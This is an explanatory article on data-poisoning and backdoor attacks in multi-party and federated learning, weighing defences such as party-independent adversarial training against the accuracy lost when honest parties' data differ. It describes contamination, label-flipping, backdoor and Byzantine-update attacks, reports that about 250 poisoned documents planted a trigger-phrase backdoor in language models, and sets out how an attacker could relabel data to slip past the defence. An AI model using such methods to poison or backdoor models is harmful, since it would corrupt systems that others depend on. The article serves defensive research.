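# Robustness to data poisoning versus accuracy when several parties with different data train one model

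## Training one model on data from several parties

In multi-party machine learning, several organisations train one model on data they hold separately. Hospitals may do it to predict disease, and banks to predict which borrowers will default. Each organisation, or party, has fewer records than it would like, and often can't share them with the others because of law, competition or privacy. Joining gives each party a model trained on everyone's data, but any of the other parties may have tampered with its share. Many defences against tampering suppress patterns that appear in only one party's data. Honest parties' data also contain such patterns, so these defences can make the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on how different the parties are.

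Suppose ten hospitals, each with 2,000 patient records, want to train a classifier that predicts from age, weight and blood tests whether a patient has diabetes. These sizes match two experiments in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019), which divided credit-card and census records among ten parties of 2,000 each. Ten is a realistic number. According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), joint training among organisations usually involves fewer than a hundred participants, while training across phones can involve up to millions. The small number matters for security because each hospital supplies a tenth of the training data, whereas one phone among a million supplies almost none of it.

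### Pooled training and federated learning

In pooled training, a central server holds all the records. In the version Hayes and Ohrimenko describe, the hospitals agree on the training code, check it, and send their encrypted records to a server whose processor shields the data even from the company running the server. The server trains a shared model on all 20,000 records and a local model on each hospital's own 2,000. It then tests both models on validation records that the hospital has set aside, and releases the shared model to that hospital only if the shared model makes fewer errors than the local one. No hospital sees another's records, which protects patients but also prevents hospitals from inspecting what the others contribute.

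In federated learning the records stay where they are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines it as a setting in which several entities solve a machine learning problem together under the coordination of a central server, and dates the term to 2016. Training runs in rounds. The server sends out the current shared model, each hospital improves it with some steps of gradient descent on its own records, and each sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, its update. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

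$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of parameters after round $t$, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is party $i$'s update, and $w_i$ is that party's share of the records, which is 0.1 for each of the ten hospitals. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

Plain averaging of this kind has no protection against a dishonest party, but it is still the norm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. All of them had some tool for privacy, but eleven had no tool for preventing poisoning.

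### What a poisoner controls

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying records. It separates this from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, the adversary does this by sending malicious updates. Dividing the threats further, by what the attacker can alter, helps in judging defences.

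The weakest attacker can only change labels. For example, a hospital could relabel some of its diabetic patients as healthy, which would make the shared model more likely to miss the disease. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and leaves the rest of each record unchanged.

An attacker who controls whole records can also choose which attributes the label is correlated with. In Hayes and Ohrimenko's contamination attack, for example, a bank plants a false link between an attribute such as gender and rejected mortgage applications, while the shared model stays useful enough for the other banks to adopt it. The attribute occurs naturally among the other banks' customers, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after training.

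In a backdoor attack, the poisoned records contain a hidden trigger, a pattern that ordinary inputs lack, such as an odd code in a free-text field. They also carry the label the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an input with the trigger. NIST points out that the attacker must therefore be able to alter data both at training and at use. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

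The strongest attacker, which theorists call a Byzantine party, sends arbitrary updates. This is possible only in federated learning, where the server never sees the records behind an update. The threat includes the other three, since a hospital could directly send any update it could produce by training on poisoned records. A hospital with a weight of 0.1 could also multiply its update by ten, which would move the shared model as far as if the hospital were the only participant.

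The release rule in pooled training protects against the crudest attack, which is to ruin the shared model. Every other hospital then keeps its local model and loses only the benefit of joining. The rule does not protect against an attacker who leaves overall accuracy high.

### A small share can be enough

For backdoors in large language models, a poisoner's influence does not seem to shrink as the honest parties add data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250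 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

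These backdoors were narrow, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in initial training survive the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a very small model, a single artificial neuron with a squared term. If the model's internal features stay fixed, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many records needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the trigger need only be about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changes in either case. Adaptation reduces the effect of dilution without removing it, which is consistent with attacks needing a near-constant number of poisoned records but does not prove that they do.

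The finding also does not extend to every kind of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoning without a trigger worsened language models' predictions of clean text, and found that the damage grew as a power of the poisoned share. A party with little data is therefore unlikely to do much damage to the shared model's general performance, but may well be able to plant a backdoor in it. None of these experiments involved hospitals or separate parties, but a hospital's share of a tenth of the records would far exceed the poisoned shares at which backdoors have worked.

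### How honest parties differ

Heterogeneity means differences between the honest parties' data distributions. Here $x$ denotes a patient's measurements and $y$ the diagnosis. Heterogeneity comes in three kinds, which affect a single shared model differently.

Hospitals can differ in the patients they see. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of hospital A, whose patients have a higher average body mass index than those of hospital B. The distribution of patient measurements, $P(x)$, differs between the hospitals, but the chance of diabetes for a patient with given measurements, $P(y\mid x)$, is the same. One model can in principle serve both hospitals perfectly well, and each hospital's data helps the model learn about patients the other rarely sees.

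The parties can have different label frequencies. *Shift Happens* (2025) notes that a disease may be more common in some regions. In that case $P(y)$ differs between parties, while $P(x\mid y)$ is the same if, for example, diabetics look alike everywhere. Suppose a certain test result is ten times as common among diabetics as among other patients. Where 5% of patients have diabetes, a patient with that result has a 34% chance of being diabetic. Where 20% do, the chance is 71%. The best guess for the same patient is therefore "no" at one hospital and "yes" at the other, and a model whose input doesn't identify the hospital must make the worse guess at one of them.

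Finally, hospitals can have different correct labels for the same input. *Global Layers* (2023) describes hospitals whose diagnostic criteria vary, so that $P(y\mid x)$ itself differs. If five of the ten hospitals diagnose diabetes at a lower blood-sugar level than the other five, patients between the two thresholds are diabetic in one group and healthy in the other. No amount of data settles the matter. A single model that does not know the hospital will be wrong for one group or the other. (The technical names are a trap here: *Shift Happens* uses "concept shift" for this case, while *Global Layers* calls it "concept drift" and keeps "concept shift" for something else.)

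Data from real hospitals combine all three. Chen and colleagues observe that people with different diseases tend to choose different hospitals, and that large hospitals have more records and misdiagnose less often. Many experiments instead divide a standard dataset among simulated parties, giving each a different mix of labels. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a review of data in federated learning, that such artificial splits mainly change label proportions and can make accuracy look higher than it would be in practice. They recommend splitting data by its real source, such as the hospital, wherever possible.

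Differences between the parties' data lower accuracy even when every party is honest and no defence is running. In one set of results that Nguyen and colleagues collect, several methods for recognising handwritten digits reached between 94% and 99% accuracy after 100 rounds when every party held a similar mix of digits. When each party held at most two of the ten digits, they reached between 72% and 96%. Researchers who ignore this effect when testing a defence will blame the defence for losses caused by the differences in data.

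Researchers measure heterogeneity in several ways, and three matter most for how much defences reduce accuracy. The base-rate gap is the difference in how often a label occurs in two parties' data. It is easy to compute but reflects only label frequencies. Gradient dissimilarity measures how far the honest parties' gradients, the directions in which their data push the model, lie from their average. It responds to all three kinds of difference, but also depends on the model and the stage of training. The third measure is the accuracy of a second classifier trained to identify which party a record came from, using only the shared model's prediction for that record. When Hayes and Ohrimenko divided census records among nine parties by occupation, such a classifier was correct 64.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance.

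### Why an unusual party can look like a poisoner

Suppose a certain gene variant is unrelated to diabetes at nine of the hospitals, but most carriers at the tenth are diabetic. The tenth hospital may serve a community in which the variant does raise the risk, in combination with another gene that is rare elsewhere. Or its patients may be like everyone else's, and somebody changed the carriers' labels. The server could receive the same 20,000 records in either case. A defence computes a model from those records, or from the updates computed from them, so it must treat the two cases alike. If it suppresses the link, the model will miss the raised risk for the tenth hospital's carriers when the data is honest, but if it keeps the link, the attack will succeed when the labels were changed.

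The link is a party-specific signal, meaning a pattern that appears in the data of one or a few parties and not in the rest, whether it is honest or planted. When an honest link and a planted one produce identical data, no procedure can tell them apart without outside information, such as repeat blood tests, medical knowledge or a set of records that everyone trusts. Some defences assume the server has a trusted set, but it helps here only if it includes patients from the tenth hospital's community. If the trusted records came only from the other nine hospitals, an honest link would look as suspicious as a planted one.

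In practice, the parties' data are rarely identical, and Nguyen and colleagues write that these differences make malicious updates harder to spot. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple checks for poisoned data: measuring accuracy separately for each label, testing whether attributes have the same distribution at every party, and leaving out one party at a time. They judged none good enough as a general defence, because the checks depended too much on the type of data, gave unreliable answers or took too much computation.

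Not every attack forces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A defence can remove a backdoor trigger without any loss to honest parties if no genuine patient record contains the trigger and the defence removes nothing else. The trade-off arises when a defence targets whatever is rare, because an unusual hospital is valuable to the group for its rare data.

### Three accuracies and the cost of a defence

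Whether a defence is worth having depends on three numbers, all measured on clean data: the accuracy of the local model, of the shared model trained without a defence, and of the shared model trained with one. The defence cost is the accuracy lost by using the defence when nobody attacks:

$$\text{defence cost} = A_{\text{undefended}} - A_{\text{defended}}$$

Say a hospital's local model is right for 78% of patients, the undefended shared model for 84% and the defended one for 82%. The defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but the hospital still gains four by joining. If the defended model scored 77%, the hospital would do better to use its local model, however well the defence worked against attackers. So the accuracy lost to the defence has to stay below the original gain from joining, $A_{\text{undefended}} - A_{\text{local}}$. How well the defence protects the model has to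 be measured separately, using accuracy and attack success rate under an actual attack.

Published losses in accuracy from these defences are often small. Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence trains the model so that its predictions do not reveal which party supplied the data. In the census experiment with nine occupations, it lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.9%. Nguyen and colleagues list one defence that lowered accuracy by three points on a standard image dataset, and another whose accuracy on that dataset was nearly one point higher than with no defence. These figures come from different models and different divisions of the data, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

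These figures are also averages. With nine parties of equal size, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points if every party loses 0.6, but also if eight lose nothing and the ninth loses 5.4. The second pattern is the greater concern given how these defences work, and an overall accuracy figure cannot rule it out. Greater heterogeneity can also shrink a very unusual hospital's net gain from joint training, because other hospitals' records may help it less and a defence may remove more of the signal it contributes.

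## Training a model whose predictions do not reveal the party

Hayes and Ohrimenko designed party-independent training to stop one particular attack, the contamination attack. The defence depends closely on how that attack works.

### The contamination attack

The false link helps the attacker only if the other parties receive the shared model. Under the release rule, the server sends the shared model only to parties whose local models it outperforms, so most of what the attacker contributes must be useful.

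The attacker chooses an attribute value, a label, and a number of records to alter. It starts with records that already have the chosen label and sets their attribute to the chosen value. If it runs out of these, it takes records with other labels and changes both the attribute and the label. In one experiment, the attacker created a false link between single men and missed credit-card payments. It first took customers who had missed payments and changed their records to list them as single men. These records kept their true labels, so an auditor who checked only payment histories would find nothing wrong with them.

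Hayes and Ohrimenko measure success by contamination accuracy, the share of validation records with the attribute value $a$ that the shared model $f_*$ assigns to the attacker's label $l$:

$$\text{contamination accuracy} = \frac{|\{x : x_{\text{attr}} = a \text{ and } f_*(x) = l\}|}{|\{x : x_{\text{attr}} = a\}|}$$

A high value is bad for the honest parties, despite the name. A clean model can score above zero because some single men do miss payments, so the important figure is the increase over the clean model's score. The experiments used ten parties with equal shares of three public datasets: census records (Adult), credit-card records, and newsgroup postings (News20).

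| Dataset and task | False link | Clean training set | 5% of training set contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: predict education level | Black people, low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card: predict missed payments | single men, missed payment | 11% | 23% |
| News20: predict the newsgroup's topic | the word "Computer", baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20: predict the newsgroup's topic | the word "BMW", baseball | 0% | 38% |

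Hayes and Ohrimenko averaged their results over 50 random divisions of the data. Each party held a tenth of the training set, so 5% of the training set is half of one party's records. The shared model was more accurate than a local model at every level of contamination they tried, so the server would have released it to everyone. Its lead shrank as contamination rose. They checked this on one common validation set because the datasets were too small to give each party its own. Using a common set makes little difference when the parties' data are random samples of the same dataset, but it could matter a lot when they are not.

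### Why simpler checks fell short

An appendix to the paper gives the results that led Hayes and Ohrimenko to reject the three simple checks.

Measuring precision separately for each label can identify the attacker's label when the attack is large. Precision is the share of records given a label that really have it. On Adult, with all of the attacker's records contaminated, precision was worse for the attacker's label than for the others. This difference shrank when fewer records were contaminated. On News20, which has 20 labels, precision varied so much between labels that the check was unreliable. Even a successful check would identify only the label, and the parties would still have to work out which attribute the attacker had used.

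The independence test worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It uses a chi-square statistic to compare how often an attribute occurs in two parties' data. When the attacker altered 1% of its own records, the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.40, the same as for two honest parties. When it altered more than 5%, they fell far below 0.05. On Adult, 5% of one party's records is only 100 records, and the attack in the table altered 1,000, so the test would have detected it easily.

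Hayes and Ohrimenko object mainly that the test assumes honest parties have similar data, which they think is unlikely in many applications. A hospital that serves an unusual community would fail the test, as a poisoner would. The test also requires either few attributes or some idea of which one to examine, and it does not suit text, where most words are rare.

The last check leaves one party out, trains a model on the rest, and measures its accuracy on that party's records. Low accuracy should indicate poisoning, but when contaminated records made up 1% to 8% of the training set, accuracy was almost the same on the attacker's data as on an honest party's. The check also requires training an extra model for every party. It shares the weakness of the independence test, since a model trained on nine similar hospitals may be inaccurate on the records of an honest tenth hospital.

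### A second model that guesses the party

Party-independent training doesn't require anyone to find the attacker. The server trains a second model, $g$, to predict which party a record came from, using only the scores that the main model, $f$, gives the possible labels for that record. The server trains $f$ both to predict labels accurately and to make $g$ fail. $f$ does not receive the record's party as an input.

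A planted link should be detectable in these outputs. Suppose half of the attacker's census records describe Black people with low education, and $f$ has learned to link the two. Then $f$ predicts low education far more often for the attacker's records than for other parties', and $g$ can use this difference to identify the attacker. Training $f$ to make $g$ fail should therefore weaken the link.

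The method comes from particle physics, where Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (*Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, 2016) wanted classifiers whose outputs did not depend on quantities that physicists know only roughly. They called such an output a "pivot", a term from statistics. Hayes and Ohrimenko replaced the uncertain physical quantity with the party's identity.

Let $\ell_f$ be the loss of $f$ on the labels and $\ell_g$ the loss of $g$ on the parties. Both are cross-entropies, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The server looks for

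$$\min_f \max_g \left[\, \ell_f - c\,\ell_g \,\right]$$

where the weight $c$ sets how much label accuracy the server will give up to hide the party. The inner maximisation makes $g$ as good as possible, since a larger value of the expression means a smaller $\ell_g$. If ten parties are equally large and the outputs of $f$ contain no information about them, the best $g$ can do is give each party a probability of 0.1, for a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. Louppe and colleagues train the two models in turn, with several steps for $g$ while $f$ stays fixed and then a step for $f$ while $g$ stays fixed.

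Hayes and Ohrimenko tried two versions of the penalty on $f$. One lowers the probability that $g$ gives to the correct party. The other pushes the output of $g$ towards equal probabilities for all parties, and they used it when the attacker controlled several parties. They set the weight $c$ to 3, at which training converged on all three datasets. They don't report how a different weight would change accuracy or protection.

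Proposition 1 in their paper, taken from Louppe and colleagues, describes the ideal outcome. Let $Q$ be the party, $F$ the output of $f$, and $H$ entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The lowest loss any $f$ can reach is $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains when the input is known. The proposition is that if the game has a solution with $\ell_f = H(Y \mid X)$ and $\ell_g = H(Q)$, then $f$ is an optimal classifier and its output is independent of the party.

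The proof is short. For any fixed $f$, the best $g$ gives the true probability of each party given the output, so its loss is $H(Q \mid F)$. With $c = 1$, $f$ therefore minimises $\ell_f - H(Q \mid F)$. The first term can't fall below $H(Y \mid X)$, and $H(Q \mid F)$ can't exceed $H(Q)$, which gives

$$\ell_f - H(Q \mid F) \;\geq\; H(Y \mid X) - H(Q)$$

The two sides are equal only if $f$ is optimal and $H(Q \mid F) = H(Q)$. The second condition means that knowing the output doesn't reduce uncertainty about the party, so the output and the party are independent.

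When the party affects what the best predictions are, there may be no model whose predictions are both optimal and independent of the party. Louppe and colleagues point out that $f$ can then be either optimal or independent, and the weight determines which. Their toy example, with two clouds of points in a plane, had no ideal solution. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that the same can happen with parties. The proof also assumes that both models are flexible enough to represent the ideal solution, and neither paper proves that training will reach it.

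Giving up accuracy for independence can still be the right choice. In one of Louppe and colleagues' physics examples, a weight of 10 made the classifier less accurate but made the final result more statistically significant, which is what the physicists cared about.

### The theorem on contamination

Let $Z$ be a variable that describes the contaminated data, and suppose the party's identity $Q$ determines it, so that $H(Z \mid Q) = 0$. By Theorem 1, if the output of $f$ is independent of the party, it is also independent of $Z$.

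The proof uses a lemma. If $V$ determines $U$, then $H(W \mid V) \leq H(W \mid U)$ for any $W$. Anyone who knows $V$ also knows $U$, and extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. Taking $Z$ for $U$, $Q$ for $V$ and $F$ for $W$ gives

$$H(F) = H(F \mid Q) \leq H(F \mid Z) \leq H(F)$$

The equality on the left holds because $F$ and $Q$ are independent. The first inequality is the lemma, and the second holds for any two variables. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so $H(F \mid Z) = H(F)$, which means $F$ is independent of $Z$.

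This result is attractive because the server needs no information about the attack, including who the attacker is and which attribute and label the attacker chose.

However, the assumption about $Z$ doesn't fit the experiments very well. With 5% contamination, half of the attacker's records are altered and half are clean, so knowing that a record came from the attacker doesn't determine whether it is contaminated, and $H(Z \mid Q)$ is 0.1 bits instead of zero. If $Z$ instead indicates whether a record came from an attacker, the party's identity does determine it, and the theorem guarantees that the outputs have the same distribution for the attacker's records as for everyone else's. This is weaker than a guarantee that $f$ has not learned the false link.

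### Results under attack

Hayes and Ohrimenko tested the defence against a single attacking party that contaminated 10% of the training set on Adult and Credit Card and 5% on News20. On all three datasets, party-independent training greatly reduced contamination accuracy compared with the undefended shared model. On Adult, contamination accuracy stayed close to the local model's level however many records the attacker altered, whether the false link was to low or high education.

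Under attack, the defended model was also more accurate than both the undefended shared model and the local model on every dataset. The defence increased accuracy, presumably by preventing errors that contamination caused.

The researchers also let the attacker control between one and nine of the ten parties on Adult, and report that the defence still reduced contamination accuracy when seven were malicious. The total number of contaminated records stayed fixed at 5% or 10% of the training set, so this test was less demanding than it sounds. At 10%, seven malicious parties share 2,000 altered records, or about 286 each, so about 86% of each one's data is clean. The experiment tested whether spreading the poison more thinly would hide it from $g$, but not what happens when most of the data is poisoned.

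In all of these experiments, the honest parties held random samples of the same dataset. Only the attacker stood out, so there were almost no other differences between parties for $f$ to hide. This is the easiest case for the defence, both for protection and for accuracy.

### The one test with different parties

The parties' data really differed in only one of Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, which divided Adult by occupation into nine parties of roughly equal size. A fresh classifier that guessed the party from the model's outputs was right for 64.2% of training records without the defence and 19.3% with it, against 11.1% by chance. The defence therefore removed about 85% of the classifier's advantage over chance, while the model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.9%. Hayes and Ohrimenko conclude that the method works "at no cost to model performance".

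That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. All the records were clean, so the experiment measured the accuracy lost to the defence but not the protection it gives. It is unknown whether the defence still stops a contamination attack when the honest parties differ, and there is some reason to doubt it. When $g$ can already identify the party behind most records from occupation, a planted link is only one of many differences that $f$'s predictions must not reveal, and the penalty may mainly suppress the others.

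The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the validation set was the same 10,000 records as in the other Adult experiments, each accuracy figure has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0045$$

or 0.45 percentage points. Treating the two figures as independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.64 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.9.

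Testing both models on the same records should narrow the interval, and how much depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens for 10% of the records, the interval runs from about zero to a loss of 1.2 points. Either way, the result is consistent with no loss and with a loss about twice the one reported.

These intervals account only for the choice of validation records. Accuracy also varies with the network's random starting values, and averaging over many runs would reduce this variation. The paper mentions 50 runs for the attack experiments but does not give the number for the occupation experiment, so the two accuracies in that experiment may each come from a single run.

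The paper gives no accuracy for the local models in this experiment either, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit of joining remained. For comparison, *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) measured how much an honest party gained by pooling its data with one other party. The gains ranged from 0.58% to 5.90% across several datasets, including Adult with 2,000 records per party. A loss of 0.6 points would cancel the smallest of these gains and about a tenth of the largest.

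There are no accuracies for individual occupations, and a two-point loss for one occupation would have been hard to distinguish from noise. An occupation would have about 1,100 of the 10,000 validation records, so its accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 1.4 points.

The small loss of accuracy may also understate what the defence removed. Adult has four education levels, so a classifier that saw only the predicted level could give at most four different answers about the party. With nine equal parties, it would be right at most 4/9 of the time, or 44%. The actual classifier was right 64.2% of the time, so some of the information about occupation must have been in the exact scores. The defence can scramble those scores without changing which level scores highest, and this leaves accuracy unchanged. A hospital that used the predicted risk itself, for example to decide which patients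 to call in first, might notice a loss that this experiment could not measure.

### Honest differences disappear too

Theorem 1 applies to any $Z$ that the party's identity determines, whether or not the party is malicious. Honest differences between parties often meet this condition better than contamination does. For example, if a hospital diagnoses diabetes at a lower blood-sugar level than the others, its identity determines its threshold. By the same proof, predictions that are independent of the party are also independent of the threshold.

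The same applies to how common a disease is. Suppose 5% of patients have diabetes at one hospital and 20% at another. If the model's outputs have the same distribution at both, it predicts diabetes for the same share of patients at each, and that share is wrong for at least one hospital. The next section derives the smallest loss of accuracy this can cause.

The penalty even affects differences that would do no harm in ordinary joint training. For example, suppose the same measurements always imply the same risk at two hospitals, but one has heavier patients. A perfectly accurate model would predict more diabetes there, and $g$ could use this to guess the hospital. To make $g$ fail, $f$ would have to underestimate risk at the hospital with heavier patients, overestimate it at the other, or both.

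Louppe and colleagues describe a variant that requires outputs to have the same distribution across parties only among records with the same label, so a hospital with more diabetics could still have more positive predictions. Hayes and Ohrimenko didn't test this variant with parties. It would also group records by the labels that the parties report, which a poisoner can change.

But party-specific signal isn't always worth keeping. Some of it reflects a laboratory's equipment or procedures and would cause errors elsewhere. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of training to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sample attributes that vary between datasets. On data from a separate drug study, its model distinguished the baseline groups in every case, while conventional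 models failed in at least one. Parties that mainly want a model for new hospitals may therefore gain from the defence even when nobody attacks, though a party that wants good predictions for its own unusual patients stands to lose more accuracy.

### A false link that the penalty can't affect

The defence also fails in the opposite case, where every hospital has the same mix of patients and the inputs are therefore independent of the party. The outputs of any model $f$ are then independent of the party too, because they depend only on the inputs. The best $g$ has a loss of $H(Q)$ for every $f$, so the penalty is constant, and training $f$ with it is the same as training without it.

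An attacker can exploit this by changing only the labels. Suppose a gene variant is equally common at all ten hospitals, and carriers have the same true probability $p$ of diabetes at each. One hospital relabels all of its carriers as diabetic. A model that fits the pooled data learns a false link between the variant and diabetes and applies it at every hospital, so $g$ cannot infer the hospital from the model's outputs.

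The attack is weaker than the original one, though. If the attacking parties have a share $s$ of all carriers, the pooled data put the carriers' risk at $(1-s)\,p + s$. This exceeds one half, and changes the predicted diagnosis, when

$$p > \frac{1/2 - s}{1 - s}$$

With one attacker among ten equal hospitals, $s = 0.1$ and the threshold is 44%. The attack changes the diagnosis only for carriers whose honest risk is between 44% and 50%. With three colluding hospitals, the threshold falls to 29%.

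In Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, the attacker also changes the inputs. Suppose 10% of patients have the variant, so that the nine honest hospitals have 1,800 carriers in total, and the attacker alters its data until 1,000 of its own 2,000 records show carriers with diabetes. It then supplies 36% of all carriers, and the threshold is 22%. But half of its patients are now carriers, so its outputs differ enough for $g$ to recognise them. The defence would therefore push a careful attacker towards the weaker method of changing only the labels, which helps, but much less than removing every planted link would.

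A NeurIPS reviewer criticised Hayes and Ohrimenko for not testing attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. According to the review, in their reply they relied on the guarantee that holds when the game between $f$ and $g$ converges. The reviewer answered that convergence depends on the choice of $c$. Even perfect convergence would not help against an attacker who changes only labels, because the penalty is constant from the start.

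The argument also applies to true links. Suppose the variant really does raise the risk at one hospital. The defence leaves the link intact if carriers are equally common everywhere, but tends to suppress it if they are concentrated at that hospital. The outcome depends on whether the link makes a party's predictions look different overall, regardless of whether the link is true.

In federated learning, a defence can also examine each party's update, which relabelling changes even when the party's inputs look ordinary. *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2022) applies a related idea to these updates. The server changes a parameter only if enough parties' updates move it in the same direction, and it discards extreme values. On three datasets of emails, images and tweets, this lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by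 61.6% on average and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 1.2%, compared with plain averaging. The analysis assumes that the honest parties' best local models lie within a limited distance of one another and that the attacker's lies outside the region they span. If an honest party's data favour a change that few others support, the server would not make that change.

### Whether hidden information stays hidden

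The theorem requires the outputs to be exactly independent of the party. A low success rate for $g$ during training is not good evidence of that, because a different classifier may succeed where $g$ fails.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets. They trained a network to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, while also training it to hide the author's race, gender or age from a second network. By the end, the second network was right about 50% of the time, which is chance level. They then froze the main network and used the same tweets to train a new classifier with the same design as the second network. This classifier recovered the hidden attribute with between 56% and 63% accuracy. On tweets the main network had never seen, accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

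Making the second network larger, giving it more weight, and using several such networks at once each helped, but none removed the information completely. With a weight above 5, training on the main task became too unstable to work.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, repeated this kind of test on more datasets. In two of them, the hidden attribute was the identity of a text's author. These two are close to the multi-party problem because each author contributes their own texts, just as each party contributes its own records. In the results below, chance means always guessing the most common answer.

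| Dataset: task, hidden attribute | Task accuracy without and with hiding | Recovery of the attribute without and with hiding | Recovery by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: author's age, author | 76.2% → 58.0% | 38.5% → 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Yelp: review score, author | 57.8% → 56.8% | 33.1% → 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Health: mortality index, patient's age | 84.3% → 80.2% | 32.5% → 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Places365: indoors or outdoors, type of scene | 91.4% → 90.8% | 31.0% → 12.6% | 1.4% |

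The Twitter and Yelp results show how much the loss of accuracy can depend on differences between contributors. An author's age is the same for all of that author's tweets, so hiding the author also hides the age the model has to predict, and accuracy fell by 18 points. On Yelp, where one author can give both good and bad reviews, it fell by one point. The Twitter authors resemble parties that each hold only one label. Hayes and Ohrimenko's split by occupation probably produced parties that differed much less, since people in one occupation can have different levels of education.

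Increasing the weight didn't solve the problem. On Twitter and on a set of face images, it hurt performance on the main task while recovery fell only slightly or not at all. On Yelp, recovery became easier. Song and Shmatikov also trained a network to convert the censored features back into something like uncensored ones, which raised recovery on Places365 from 12.6% to 19.7%.

There is also a theoretical reason why this kind of training can fail. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case in which the hidden attribute matches the task label for the records closest to the decision boundary. The second network can then predict the attribute from the task features alone, so it can be equally accurate whether or not the unwanted features are present. Its accuracy therefore provides no training signal for removing them from the main model. Something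 similar could happen when the parties' label frequencies differ, because predicting the label well then helps to identify the party.

These results don't carry over directly to Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence. The text and image experiments tried to remove information from the many numbers in a network's internal features, whereas party-independent training removes it only from the few final scores. Hayes and Ohrimenko also tested their result properly, with a fresh classifier, which identified the party 19.3% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. Information that remains inside the network doesn't affect the predictions the parties receive, but it could matter if a party gets the model itself and trains it further on its own data.

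Ohrimenko later became more cautious about the approach, at least for privacy. Zhang, Ohrimenko and colleagues considered adversarial training as a way to stop one party from learning about another's data. They wrote that such techniques have no provable worst-case guarantees and that other researchers had shown them ineffective for privacy.

More recent work has tried to do without the second network. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that suitable classifiers could still partly recover hidden attributes after existing methods, including adversarial ones, had been applied to language models. Their method minimises a direct statistical measure of dependence between the features and the attribute. For a suitable choice of functions, this measure is zero only when the two are independent. They remove the attribute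 gradually, which lets them plot how task accuracy falls as more of it is removed. Accuracy fell less for features from more capable language models, which separate the attribute from the task more cleanly.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem this solves. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removal that withstands every kind of classifier "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a method with its own guarantee, and also repeats the warning that adversarial training alone does not ensure removal.

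None of these papers repeats the contamination experiments, so the effect on poisoning of removing more information about the party is untested. Replacing $g$ with a direct measure of dependence could fix the problem that $g$ may be too weak to find what $f$ still reveals. It would not help against an attacker who changes only labels while all parties have the same mix of inputs, because the outputs of $f$ are independent of the party in that case.

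## The least accuracy that party-independent predictions can cost

Predictions that are independent of the party must contain errors when the parties' label frequencies differ. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on these errors. The paper studies fairness between groups such as men and women, but the proof doesn't depend on what the groups are, so it applies to parties as well. The bound holds for every training method, so replacing the second network in party-independent training with something better would not bring the errors below this bound.

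### A floor set by the base-rate gap

Take two parties and a yes-or-no label. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be their base rates, the shares of their records with a positive label. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares that the model labels positive, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the model's error rates. If the predictions are independent of the party, then

$$e_1 + e_2 \;\geq\; |\pi_1 - \pi_2|$$

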